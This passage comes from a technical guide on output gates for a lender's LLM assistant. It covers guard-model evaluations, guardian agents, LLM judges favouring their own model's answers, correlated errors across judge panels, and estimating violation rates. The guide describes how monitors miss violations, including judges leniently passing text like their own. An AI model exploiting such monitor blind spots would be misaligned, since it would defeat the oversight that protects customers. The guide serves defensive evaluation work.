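This share shrinks as violations become rarer. If the lender improved the assistant until only 0.3% of drafts broke a rule, the same gate would stop 270 violations and 4,985 acceptable messages, so only 5% of the blocked messages would be bad. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If one query in 10,000 is malicious and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the others, it blocks about 100 harmless queries for each malicious one. A gate can therefore become more of a nuisance as the assistant improves, and the lender may eventually want to loosen or remove some checks.

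#### Adding a second check

The lender could send the 7,550 flagged messages to a second check and block only those it also flags. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, it would flag 2,430 of the 2,700 violations and only about 240 of the 4,850 acceptable messages. The lender could instead run both checks on every draft and block whatever either of them flags.

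| Arrangement | Violations sent | Acceptable messages blocked | Share of blocked messages that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 3,000 | 0 | n/a |
| One check | 300 | 4,850 | 36% |
| Block if both checks flag | 570 | About 240 | 91% |
| Block if either check flags | 30 | About 9,460 | 24% |

Requiring both checks to agree removes 95% of the false alarms but lets another 270 violations through. That is worth accepting for clumsy reminders but not for false reasons in refusal letters, where the lender might prefer to block a draft if either check flags it.

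The figures for two checks hold only if the checks make different mistakes. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, at least 2,425 acceptable messages would stay blocked, making up about half of all blocked messages.

A person could do the second check. Reading 7,550 messages at three minutes each takes about 380 hours a month, the work of a little over two full-time staff. If an automatic check comes first and staff read only the roughly 2,670 messages that both checks flag, the reading takes about 134 hours.

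#### What to do with a blocked message

The simplest response to a blocked draft is to have the assistant write another, but each new version that still breaks a rule has another 10% chance of passing the check. If the assistant writes three faulty versions in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. The lender should allow one new attempt and then pass the message to a person or use a fixed template. It should also log the rejected drafts so that staff can see when the assistant keeps making the same mistake.

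### When the gate itself fails

A gate can crash, lose its connection or take too long. The lender has to decide beforehand whether the system should then block everything (failing closed) or let everything pass (failing open).

The assistant sends about 140 messages an hour, so a four-hour failure affects roughly 550. If the gate fails open, customers receive about 17 faulty messages in that time instead of the usual two. If it fails closed, all 550 have to wait. Neither choice suits every use:

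- Reminders can fail closed, because a reminder that arrives a few hours late does little harm.
- Explanations of refusals should also fail closed, with trained staff taking over the urgent ones.
- Answers about repayments can switch to a template that gives the customer's balance and promises a reply from a person.
- Fee waivers and other actions should always fail closed, since reversing an action is usually harder than delaying it.

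If the LLM judge is unavailable but the programs still work, the lender need not hold every draft. It could send replies to existing borrowers and hold those to applicants, which are the ones likely to contain a promise of approval. If it sends any messages unchecked, it should mark them in the log and check them afterwards.

A gate that keeps running but has stopped checking is more dangerous than one that crashes. For example, if someone changes the layout of the price table, the program might find no fees to compare and pass every draft. To prevent this, the program should return an error, not a pass, whenever it cannot read the table. The lender can also track how many drafts the gate blocks. It normally blocks about 250 a day, so a day with none probably means the gate is faulty. The lender would find the fault sooner by sending a known bad draft through the gate every hour, with a safeguard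 that keeps it from reaching a customer even if the gate passes it.

### Keeping the gate separate

SE-ML argues that a model and its check should be separate so that one fault does not disable both. For the lender's gate, this means separate code, weights and hosting.

If the assistant and the fee test use the same code to read the price table, and that code loads last year's table by mistake, the assistant quotes the old fee and the test confirms it. The test should read the official table with separate code. Separate code won't catch errors in the official table, so somebody still has to check the table.

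Shared weights create the same problem for rules about meaning, because a model may accept its own misreading of a rule.

Shared hosting matters most when a service partly fails. A complete outage stops both the drafts and the checks, so no unchecked messages go out. But if the host starts cutting off long inputs, the assistant may keep writing while the judge receives only the first half of each draft. An intruder who gained control of a shared server could also switch off the gate. The assistant's login should not be able to change the gate's rules, and the lender's risk function should approve every change.

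### Built-in filters compared with the lender's own checks

Producers and hosting companies run their own filters, usually to catch general harms such as violence, hate speech and instructions for crime. These filters do not contain the lender's price table, so they cannot run the fee test. They might still detect broader problems, such as bad financial advice, and several outside evaluations give some evidence of how well they do this.

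#### What the evaluations found

Gehrmann and colleagues at Bloomberg tested four published guard models, which are language models trained to flag unacceptable text. They used 7,340 outputs from financial question-answering systems that testers had tried to provoke, of which trained annotators judged 772 unacceptable. They measured false alarms on 649 ordinary business questions written by experts. They ran each guard with its default instructions and again with finance categories added.

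| Guard model | Bad outputs caught, default | Ordinary questions flagged, default | Bad outputs caught, finance categories added | Ordinary questions flagged, finance categories added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1% | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 0.2% | 13% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 11% | 0.5% | 12% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 2% | 0.0% | 25% | 32.8% |

By default, the guard models rarely flagged ordinary questions but missed at least 88% of the bad outputs. Adding categories substantially helped only ShieldGemma, which then flagged a third of the ordinary questions. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that training had tied the models to their original categories. If so, the lender cannot get a good approval test by describing its rule to an existing guard model. It would have to train a classifier on its own graded drafts or use a more capable model as a judge.

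The guards also did worse than in their developers' tests, even on the harms they were designed for. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.94 on its developers' test, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. On the most comparable category in the Bloomberg data, it scored 0.34. The category definitions differ somewhat, but Gehrmann and colleagues think this explains little of the drop. Their data come from investment and capital markets rather than consumer lending, so the lender's results could be better or worse.

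Some newer guards have more balanced error rates. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards on general safety and found that PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. A gate with that false-alarm rate would stop about 8,800 of the lender's acceptable drafts each month. *Exstill* (2026) reports that four public guards flagged between 6.8% and 29.2% of harmless content, but the company behind the paper makes a competing guard and so has an interest in showing that the others perform poorly.

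Commercial services also make both kinds of error. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) sent more than five million queries to five of them. All five let through too much coded hate speech and blocked too many posts that argued against hate speech. In one of the legal tests in *Poly-Guard* (2025), Llama Guard 2 flagged every acceptable item and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety flagged none. Azure's result could mean it is accurate or it hardly flags anything.

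Guards also differ in what they classify as unsafe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three of them on the same 257,210 sentences, and the number flagged ranged from 3,921 to 10,800. A company could therefore nearly triple its apparent number of unsafe texts by changing guards, though these counts do not show which guard was right.

False-alarm rates also depend heavily on the test material. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged an average of 0.06% of queries from five sets of mostly harmless data. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, flagged 6.8% of the harmless content in *Exstill*. The difference probably comes mainly from how closely the harmless texts resembled harmful ones, though the newer model may also be stricter. The lender should test candidate filters on a few hundred of its own drafts rather than trust any single figure from a supplier.

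All these tests covered guards that outsiders can query separately. Filters inside a hosted model are harder to evaluate, because a customer who gets a refusal often cannot tell whether it came from the filter or the model.

#### The case for built-in filters

Built-in filters save the customer the work of building and maintaining filters, and they can run on the same machines as the model, with little delay. The producer also sees misuse across all its customers, so it can respond to a new kind of attack before most customers encounter it.

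The producer can use information that its customers cannot see. The *SingProbe Technical Report* compares external guards with guards that read a model's internal activity and score the response as the model writes it. Such a guard could stop a harmful answer partway through. The lender can read only the finished text of its rented model, so it would have to switch to an open-weight model to build one.

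The lender should therefore leave the built-in filters on and add its own checks for the rules that only it knows. The producer's filter is probably better at catching general harms than anything a lender would write. But the producer decides how strict that filter is and can change it without notice, which is another reason to rerun the private test prompts regularly.

### Guardian agents

Companies now sell independent run-time checks under the name "guardian agents". Gartner (2025) uses the term for AI-based technologies that oversee other AI systems. It divides them into reviewers, which check content, monitors, which record actions for follow-up, and protectors, which can change or block actions. In February 2026 Gartner published a market guide to these products.

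According to *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, an anonymous online summary of Gartner's guide, the guide's main argument is that a vendor's safeguards work only within its own cloud. An agent may run on one company's platform, fetch data from a second and hand part of the job to an agent on a third. The first company's controls cannot govern what happens on the other two. In a passage that Orchid Security quotes in The Hacker News, Gartner concludes that large organisations will need their own "independent guardian agent layers".

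This argument about coverage is separate from the one about conflicts of interest. A company that ran everything on one platform would have no gap between clouds, but the platform's owner would still be judging its own product. A layer that covers every cloud is also not independent of a producer that sells it.

Many of those who spread the argument would profit from it. Orchid Security and AgilePoint are both on the guide's list of vendors, and AgilePoint advertises its own control layer beside the free copies of the guide it gives away. The list also includes Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud and Microsoft, the kind of platform companies whose controls the guide describes as insufficient.

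Microsoft announced its own Guardian Agents in October 2026. *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that they supervise a company's AI agents and intervene as the risk of an action rises. Microsoft also argued that good oversight requires access to a model's reasoning as well as its inputs and outputs. This argument favours companies with access to the model and supports the use of built-in filters.

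In *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells*, Neely (2026) reports that Microsoft's security chief wrote that advanced models "cannot be trusted", whatever their origin. Neely objects that Microsoft "sells the watcher" and profits from the fear it creates, but gives its warning some weight because the company has invested billions in the technology it criticises. He advises executives to ask who can stop an agent, and whether that person answers to them or to the supplier.

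The market is still young, and the guide described most deployments as prototypes or pilots. In June 2025 Gartner expected guardian agents to make up at least 10 to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. The summary of the 2026 guide gives a lower figure, at least 6%, though the two forecasts may define the market differently.

A guardian agent that relies on a language model makes the same two kinds of error as any other checker, so a buyer should ask for its sensitivity and specificity and work out how many false alarms to expect. The lender does not need one yet because all the assistant's messages leave through one email service, and a gate just before that service covers them wherever the model runs. If the lender later used agents from several suppliers to change loans and move money, it would need the same rules at each point where an agent can act, and a shared layer might then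 be worth the cost.

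## Choosing a checker that does not share the producer's errors

A guardian agent from an independent company may still run on the same language model as the assistant it oversees. The producer would not own or pay this checker, but the checker could still be lenient because of self-preference, and it could misread the rules in the same ways as the assistant. Shared errors are harder to avoid than self-preference, because models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

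### Evidence that judges favour their own model

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer an existing set of 620 questions from practising US doctors. Two models each came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst. The answers appeared in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them.

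On average, a judge placed its own model's answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed the same answer. The calculation for each answer is:

answer rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the answer's own model

Rank 1 is the best, so if the outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and its own model ranks it second, the bias is 2. Every judge ranks the same text, so a model does not get a high bias score just for writing good answers. Claude Opus 5's bias was only 0.97, even though it ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, because the outside judges also ranked it first overall. The smaller Qwen model ranked its own answers above just 18.8% of the others, yet still placed them 0.32 positions higher than the outside judges did. The largest bias was 2.94, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

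The researchers also varied the conditions.

| Condition | Questions | Average bias, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Names hidden, five grading criteria | 620 | 1.22 |
| Names hidden, no criteria | 100 | 1.26 |
| Names hidden, on the questions used for the next test | 200 | 1.24 |
| Names shown | 200 | 1.15 |
| Both answers from the judge's family, compared with judges from other families | 620 | 1.27 |

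Neither hiding the names nor giving the judges criteria removed the bias. The average in the last row shows an equally strong preference within model families, but it includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so we cannot tell how much of that preference is for other models in the family.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated a judge's preference for its own answers from its preference for answers from its model family. It tested four open-weight families, and no judge graded its own answers. Judges chose between pairs of answers, and an answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from its sister model in the same family than from judges in other families. The effect appeared in all four families, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

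Familiar wording may explain much of this family effect. The judge models gave each word fragment in a sister model's text about twice the probability they gave fragments in other text. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the effect shrank by 61%. That is a correlation, so it does not prove that familiarity caused the preference.

Other explanations remain even when the answer is held fixed. A model that tends to write long, cautious answers may also reward them whoever wrote them, and the formula would count this as self-preference. A judge may also be right about its own answer when the other seven are wrong. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with doctors' judgements, so they could not tell how often this happened. The first explanation should worry the lender as much as favouritism would, because either way the judge would be lenient towards the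 kind of text the assistant tends to write.

### Studies that find little or no self-preference

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies mistook guessing for favouritism. A model that could not solve a question may also be unable to grade answers to it, so when it prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one, it may be guessing. Earlier studies counted this as self-preference.

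Roytburg and colleagues therefore measured how often the same judge preferred another model's wrong answer to the correct one, and counted as self-preference only how much more often it preferred its own wrong answer. They repeated four earlier studies this way and found that the judges' uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured effect on average. On a reading test, the measured self-preference of Meta's Llama 4 Scout fell from 35.3% to 6.5%. The drop was smaller for some judges, such as one Qwen model, which went from 22.3% to 11.9% on general instructions.

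In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge work that contained none of their own wording. Each of ten models chose 20 story elements from the researchers' list of 200 sentences, and did this 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. The preference shrank to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time.

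In *OPOR-Bench*, a test of AI-written reports on public reactions to crises, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also found almost no tendency for models to favour their own reports. On a five-point scale, DeepSeek-V3 scored its own reports 0.03 points higher than other models' reports, and GPT-4o scored its own 0.02 points lower.

#### What may reconcile the results

The studies differed in the material that judges saw. Chae and colleagues' judges saw only sentences that the researchers had supplied. The preference largely disappeared in that test, as expected if familiar wording causes much of it.

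For 11 of the 15 scores, the judges in *OPOR-Bench* also had a reference or the original social media posts to compare the report with, which leaves less room for the judges' own preferences. But references do not always remove the bias. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that write and grade image captions. All 12 favoured their own captions, whether or not the models had human-written captions for comparison.

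The measured self-preference also depends on how judges express a verdict. Ansari and colleagues did not allow ties in the rankings, so a slight preference could move an answer by a whole position or more. The same judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5. Four scored their own answers 0.32 to 0.67 points higher than the outside judges did, and three were within 0.1 points of them. The last, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, even though it ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Raw scores depend partly on how strict a judge is in general, but a study that used only scores could easily have found much less self-preference.

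The lender's judge would give each draft a pass or a fail, which leaves less room for the judge's taste than ranking does. Some room may remain, since Ansari and colleagues cite work by Pombal and colleagues in which self-preference persisted under yes-or-no criteria. Guessing can also do harm, because if the judge cannot recognise a false promise of approval for the same reason that the assistant wrote it, the customer still receives it.

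#### Labels can create a bias

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Judges scored selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale, no matter who had made them. A similar test with research proposals also found an effect, although the "own" label lowered the scores for feasibility.

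This seems to conflict with Ansari and colleagues' finding that showing names slightly weakened the bias. One possible reason is that a label such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" does not identify the text as the model's own, whereas "your own selection" does. The lender should leave any mention of the author out of the judge's instructions, which takes no extra work.

### Nine judges, about two votes

A common remedy for a biased judge is to have a panel vote instead. The idea goes back to Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority becomes more reliable as a jury grows, as long as each juror is right more often than not and their errors are independent. Language models' errors may not be independent, because developers train the models on similar data by similar methods.

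Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far AI judges are from making independent errors. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

For every two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. The average, φ, was 0.39. The effective number of votes is how many truly independent judges would carry as much information as the panel of k judges:

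effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

If the judges' errors are independent, averaging k judges divides the random variation by k. Correlation between the errors multiplies the remaining variation by 1 + (k − 1)φ. The formula gives the number of independent judges that would leave the same variation. For three judges at φ = 0.39, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.39) = 3 / 1.78 = 1.7 votes. If one judge costs $300 a month to read all the lender's drafts, as assumed earlier, extra judges soon become poor value.

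| Judges | Effective votes, φ = 0.39 | Effective votes, φ = 0.20 | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | $300 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | $600 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | $900 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | $1,500 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 3.5 | $2,700 |
| Unlimited | 2.6 | 5.0 | n/a |

The effective number of independent votes cannot exceed 1/φ, however many judges the lender adds. For a panel of three, halving the correlation φ would help almost as much as adding six judges.

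The result is a summary, not a forecast of accuracy. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula describes the average of standardised errors and is exact for raw errors only if all the judges' errors have the same variance. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) adds that correlations between pairs of judges do not determine how often a majority of three will be right, because that depends on how often all three are right together.

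#### What shared errors do to accuracy

Kohli therefore estimated the loss of accuracy separately, by simulating judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently. A majority vote of the simulated judges would have been right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel, a shortfall of 22 percentage points. On three other sets of questions, the shortfall was between about 7 and 14 points.

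The best single judge almost matched the panel on the first set, with 71.8%, and beat it on the others, in one case by 84.2% to 77.7%. But finding out which judge is best requires a set of correct answers to test them against.

Unanimous verdicts were more reliable than split ones, but much less reliable than unanimity suggests. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of such items. When the judges disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time.

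Better ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Kohli tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges, as well as a method that estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone. The reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they could use correct answers to set the weights. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, so no weighting of their votes could produce the right answer on those items. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

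Human annotators did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes from ten people. However, the comparison is biased in their favour because Kohli defined the correct answer as the one most people gave, so a mistake shared by most people would count as correct.

#### Whether a different family helps

Errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same model family (0.44) than between judges from different families (0.39). The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

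*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shops, found a larger difference. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its panel of 21 combinations of models and instructions was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed each individual judge. Using a checker from a different family may therefore reduce shared errors, but the size of the reduction depends on the task.

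The highest error correlation, 0.96, comes from *Unanimously Bullish*, in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models made predictions about shares. At that correlation, the three models' votes were equivalent to only 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas a majority of independent models would have been right 64.9% of the time. This probably has little bearing on checking letters, because an unexpected move in a share price makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once.

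### Where a different kind of check helps most

If more judges add little, the lender might use evidence that does not come from a language model. Two 2026 studies tested this in different ways.

#### Close votes

Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven judges decide whether 3,241 pieces of code were correct, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of a program that ran a fifth of the available tests on the code. Changing one vote could change the outcome only when the judges split 4–3, which happened in 16.2% of cases. In those cases, the replacement raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Across three main set-ups, the gain in 4–3 votes ranged from 10.4 to 23.3 points.

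The panel's effective number of votes barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.57, because the formula averages over all the cases and the gain was confined to a small share of them. A buyer who looked only at effective votes could have rejected a useful check.

Simpler arrangements did better still.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Panel of seven judges | 82.4% |
| Panel, with the test deciding 4–3 votes | 85.6% |
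| Best single judge | 87.2% |
| Test alone | 87.6% |

The test had an advantage because Shu defined correct code as code that passed the full set of tests. Such code also passes a fifth of them, so the test could never reject a correct solution. Even so, an organisation with a good program for checking a rule should first see how well the program works alone.

Close votes are less reliable than wide ones, even when judges are independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. By the same formula, a 2–1 vote among three such advisers is right 70% of the time, no better than asking one.

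#### Mistakes that every judge accepts

Most of the errors that Shu's panel made (370 of 569) came from votes that were not close. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) studied the extreme case, in which every judge accepts the same false statement.

In one experiment, three small models judged statements that had been made false by changing a number in each. The majority accepted 42.7% of the false statements, and all three models accepted 20.1%. A second check, in which the judges also saw a trusted source, missed that 20.1% when it covered only the split votes. When the judges instead saw a source for every statement the majority had accepted, they rejected all the false ones.

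This was a best case, since the sources directly contradicted the altered numbers. In a test on scientific claims with a crude search engine, the share of false claims accepted still fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 60% to around 30%, because the search often failed to find the evidence. The judges also accepted more self-contradictory statements when they had a source for every statement (13.8%) than when they had no sources (1.3%).

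The lender faces this problem with refusal letters. A letter may read well even if it gives low income as the reason for a refusal that was really due to a short credit history. Judges that see only the letter could all pass it, and adding more of them would not help. A judge that also sees the loan file might notice the error.

### A procedure for choosing

#### Start with records and programs

For each constraint, the lender should first ask whether a program can settle it, as with the fee test. If the constraint depends on meaning but the facts are on file, the lender should give the judge the relevant record along with the draft. Shared errors and self-preference do most harm when a judge has only its training to go on, and these steps make that less common.

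#### Use a different family from the producer's

If the lender still needs an LLM judge, it should choose one from a different family than the assistant's model. A smaller model from the same producer is cheap and convenient, but Awuni and colleagues' results suggest that it would favour the assistant's drafts. The lender also has to ask any checker vendor which model its product runs on, and require notice before that changes, because it could otherwise pay two suppliers for the same model.

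#### Measure the overlap on your own cases

The correlation averaged 0.39 in Kohli's main test but 0.96 for share predictions, so the lender needs to measure its own. Suppose it has 200 drafts that staff agree break the approval rule, and it tries three judges on them. Judges A and B each miss 20, and judge C misses 30.

| Pair | Violations both miss | Correlation of misses |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | 0.56 |
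| A and C | 3 | 0 |

The correlation for A and B is the share of violations both miss, minus the share expected by chance, divided by the variance of a single judge's misses: (0.06 − 0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.56. C is the least accurate judge alone, but it works better with A than B does. If the lender blocks any draft that either judge flags, A and B let through 12 of the 200 violations, while A and C let through three. The lender should run the same comparison on acceptable drafts, because C might raise many more false alarms.

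At a violation rate of 3%, staff would need more than 300 hours of random reading to find 200 violations of any kind. They can instead collect cases from complaints and earlier samples, and write some themselves. They should not rely on drafts that the present gate blocked, because those exclude the violations it misses. In Kohli's data, the estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 labelled items, but the judges were wrong about a third of the time. If the judges make fewer errors, staff will need more cases to see how much those errors overlap.

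#### Send close votes to people

With two judges, any disagreement counts as a close vote. Suppose 10,000 of the month's messages go to applicants, 300 of those messages break a rule, and each judge has the 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity assumed earlier for the gate. The result depends on how much the judges' errors overlap.

| | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on which the judges disagree | 975 | 595 |
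| Staff time, at three minutes each | 49 hours | 30 hours |
| Violations that both judges miss | 3 | 14 |

The judges with correlated errors agree more often, so they give staff less work and look more reliable, but they let through more than four times as many violations. The lender should therefore not choose a pair of judges on the basis that they rarely disagree. If both judges checked all 100,000 messages, staff would need about 300 hours a month to review even the smaller number of disagreements, so it makes sense to reserve the second judge for messages where a mistake would be serious.

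Staff also need to read a random sample of the messages that both judges passed, because the judges won't disagree when both miss the same error. They need to rerun the labelled cases whenever either model changes, and add new cases when customers start asking about new things. In one of Zhou and Lin's tests, a panel that had looked safe on one kind of false statement accepted 42.9% of false statements when the researchers switched to ones with altered numbers.

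## Measuring how often outputs break the rules

Staff read a random sample of drafts to find mistakes that both judges missed, and the lender can use the same sample to estimate its violation rate. An LLM judge could read far more drafts than staff can, but its raw count would be wrong, and correcting it takes a lot of hand labelling.

### Deciding what to count

The lender has more than one violation rate because the gate blocks some drafts. The rate among all drafts is 3%, which reflects both the rented model and the lender's instructions to it. The rate among messages that pass the gate is about 0.3%, which reflects what customers receive. Neither rate can be calculated from blocked drafts alone, so the sample has to include drafts that the gate let pass.

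The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The guidance advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, and what they are leaving out, before they run a test. The lender might measure the share of first drafts written in March that break at least one constraint in version 3 of the rules. This excludes the new versions that the assistant writes after a block. A draft that breaks two constraints counts once in the total, but staff record both.

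### Drawing the sample

A program picks 1,000 record numbers at random from the log, so every first draft has the same chance of selection. The checkers run this program themselves and save its starting number so internal audit can draw the same sample again. If most reminders go out in the first week, taking the first 1,000 drafts of the month would put too many reminders in the sample.

About 10,000 of the month's 100,000 messages go to applicants, so a random 1,000 will include only about 100 of these. If three of the 100 break a rule, the true rate for applicants could be anywhere from 1% to 8%. A lender that cares most about refusals could label 500 drafts to applicants and 500 to existing borrowers, then weight the results by each group's share of the month's messages:

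overall rate = 0.1 × rate for applicants + 0.9 × rate for borrowers

Without the weights, applicants would count five times as much as they should.

### Labelling the drafts

Two people read each draft separately, with the customer's message, the loan record and the written rules in front of them. The labelling form hides which model wrote the draft, whether the gate blocked it and what the other reader decided. Hiding the model matters most when the lender compares two suppliers, because a reader who expects the new supplier to be better may judge its drafts more leniently.

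Hiding the verdicts of automatic checkers from the people who check them is just as important. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often language models recommend products that are not in a shop's catalogue. A program looked for each recommended title in the catalogue, and a person checked its work. In a first round, the person saw only catalogue entries that the program had found, so the person could not detect the program's misses, and it appeared to have none. Ravikumar discarded those labels and started again.

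Suppose the lender's two readers label the 1,000 drafts like this:

| | Reader B: breaks a rule | Reader B: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: breaks a rule | 24 | 9 |
| Reader A: acceptable | 7 | 960 |

They agree on 98.4% of drafts, which sounds nearly perfect. But most drafts are acceptable, so two readers who handed out the same numbers of verdicts at random would agree on 93.8%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the readers used:

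kappa = (0.984 − 0.938) / (1 − 0.938) ≈ 0.74

A third person, ideally whoever is responsible for the rule, decides whether each of the 16 disputed drafts is a violation. If six are, the sample contains 30 violations in total. If most of the disputed drafts concern one rule, the lender should rewrite that rule and have the readers label the drafts again.

### Reporting the rate with its uncertainty

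Thirty violations in 1,000 drafts is a rate of 3%. A different 1,000 drafts would have given a slightly different figure, and the usual formula for the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of drafts) = 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011

The lender should therefore report 3% ± 1.1 percentage points. If it repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. To halve the margin, it would have to label four times as many drafts.

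| Drafts labelled | Margin at a 3% rate | Reading time for two people |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | ±1.7 points | 40 hours |
| 1,000 | ±1.1 points | 100 hours |
| 2,200 | ±0.7 points | 220 hours |
| 10,000 | ±0.3 points | 1,000 hours |

The formula fails when staff find no violations, because it then gives a margin of zero. If staff read 300 messages that passed the gate and all are fine, the chance of that result at a true rate of p is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. So the lender can say only that the rate is probably no higher than 1%. Dividing three by the number of messages gives roughly the same upper limit. At a true rate of about 0.3%, a sample of 300 would contain no violations more than a third of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence that the gate catches everything.

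Like the comparison of prompt runs, both calculations assume that the drafts are independent. Ten drafts from one long conversation may all be wrong for the same reason, so they provide less evidence than ten independent drafts. This problem is common in AI testing. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that some ways of computing benchmark scores produce invalid estimates of uncertainty.

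### Using a judge to count

An LLM judge could read all 100,000 drafts for $300. Suppose the lender runs a judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%, only for measurement and separately from the gate. It flags 2,550 of the 3,000 violations and 2,910 of the 97,000 acceptable drafts. In total it flags 5,460 drafts, or 5.46%, although the true violation rate is 3%.

If the lender knows how often the judge errs, it can work backwards from the flagged share to the true rate. The flagged share consists of real violations and false alarms:

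flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged share = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the lender, this is (0.0546 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0246 / 0.82 = 3.0%.

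Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, first released in November 2025) applied it to LLM judges. In the paper's simulations, intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true value, while intervals around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

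The raw violation rate is too high when violations are rare, because false alarms outnumber misses, and too low when violations are common, because misses outnumber false alarms. For the lender's judge, the two kinds of error cancel out at a violation rate of about 17%.

#### The judge's error rates are uncertain too

In practice the lender has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from drafts that people have labelled, a step known as calibration. Lee and colleagues include this extra uncertainty in the margin. In the lender's terms, with R for the true rate and F for the flagged share, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly:

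[F(1 − F) / drafts judged + (1 − R)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / acceptable drafts labelled + R² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / violations labelled] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The margin is 1.96 times the square root of this. With 100,000 drafts judged, the first term is nearly zero. The middle term adds the most to the margin, because nearly all drafts are acceptable and a small error in the specificity affects every one of them.

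If the lender calibrates the judge on 200 acceptable drafts and 200 violations, it knows the specificity only to within about 2.4 points. The margin on the corrected rate is then ±2.8 points, so the lender cannot tell a rate of 3% from one near zero. Labelling 400 random drafts by hand instead would give a margin of ±1.7 points.

With 2,000 acceptable drafts and 200 violations, the margin falls to ±0.9 points. This split is close to the best one for 2,200 labels, according to a rule of thumb that Lee and colleagues derive. But labelling 2,200 random drafts by hand would give a margin of ±0.7 points, without using a judge or having to find 200 violations.

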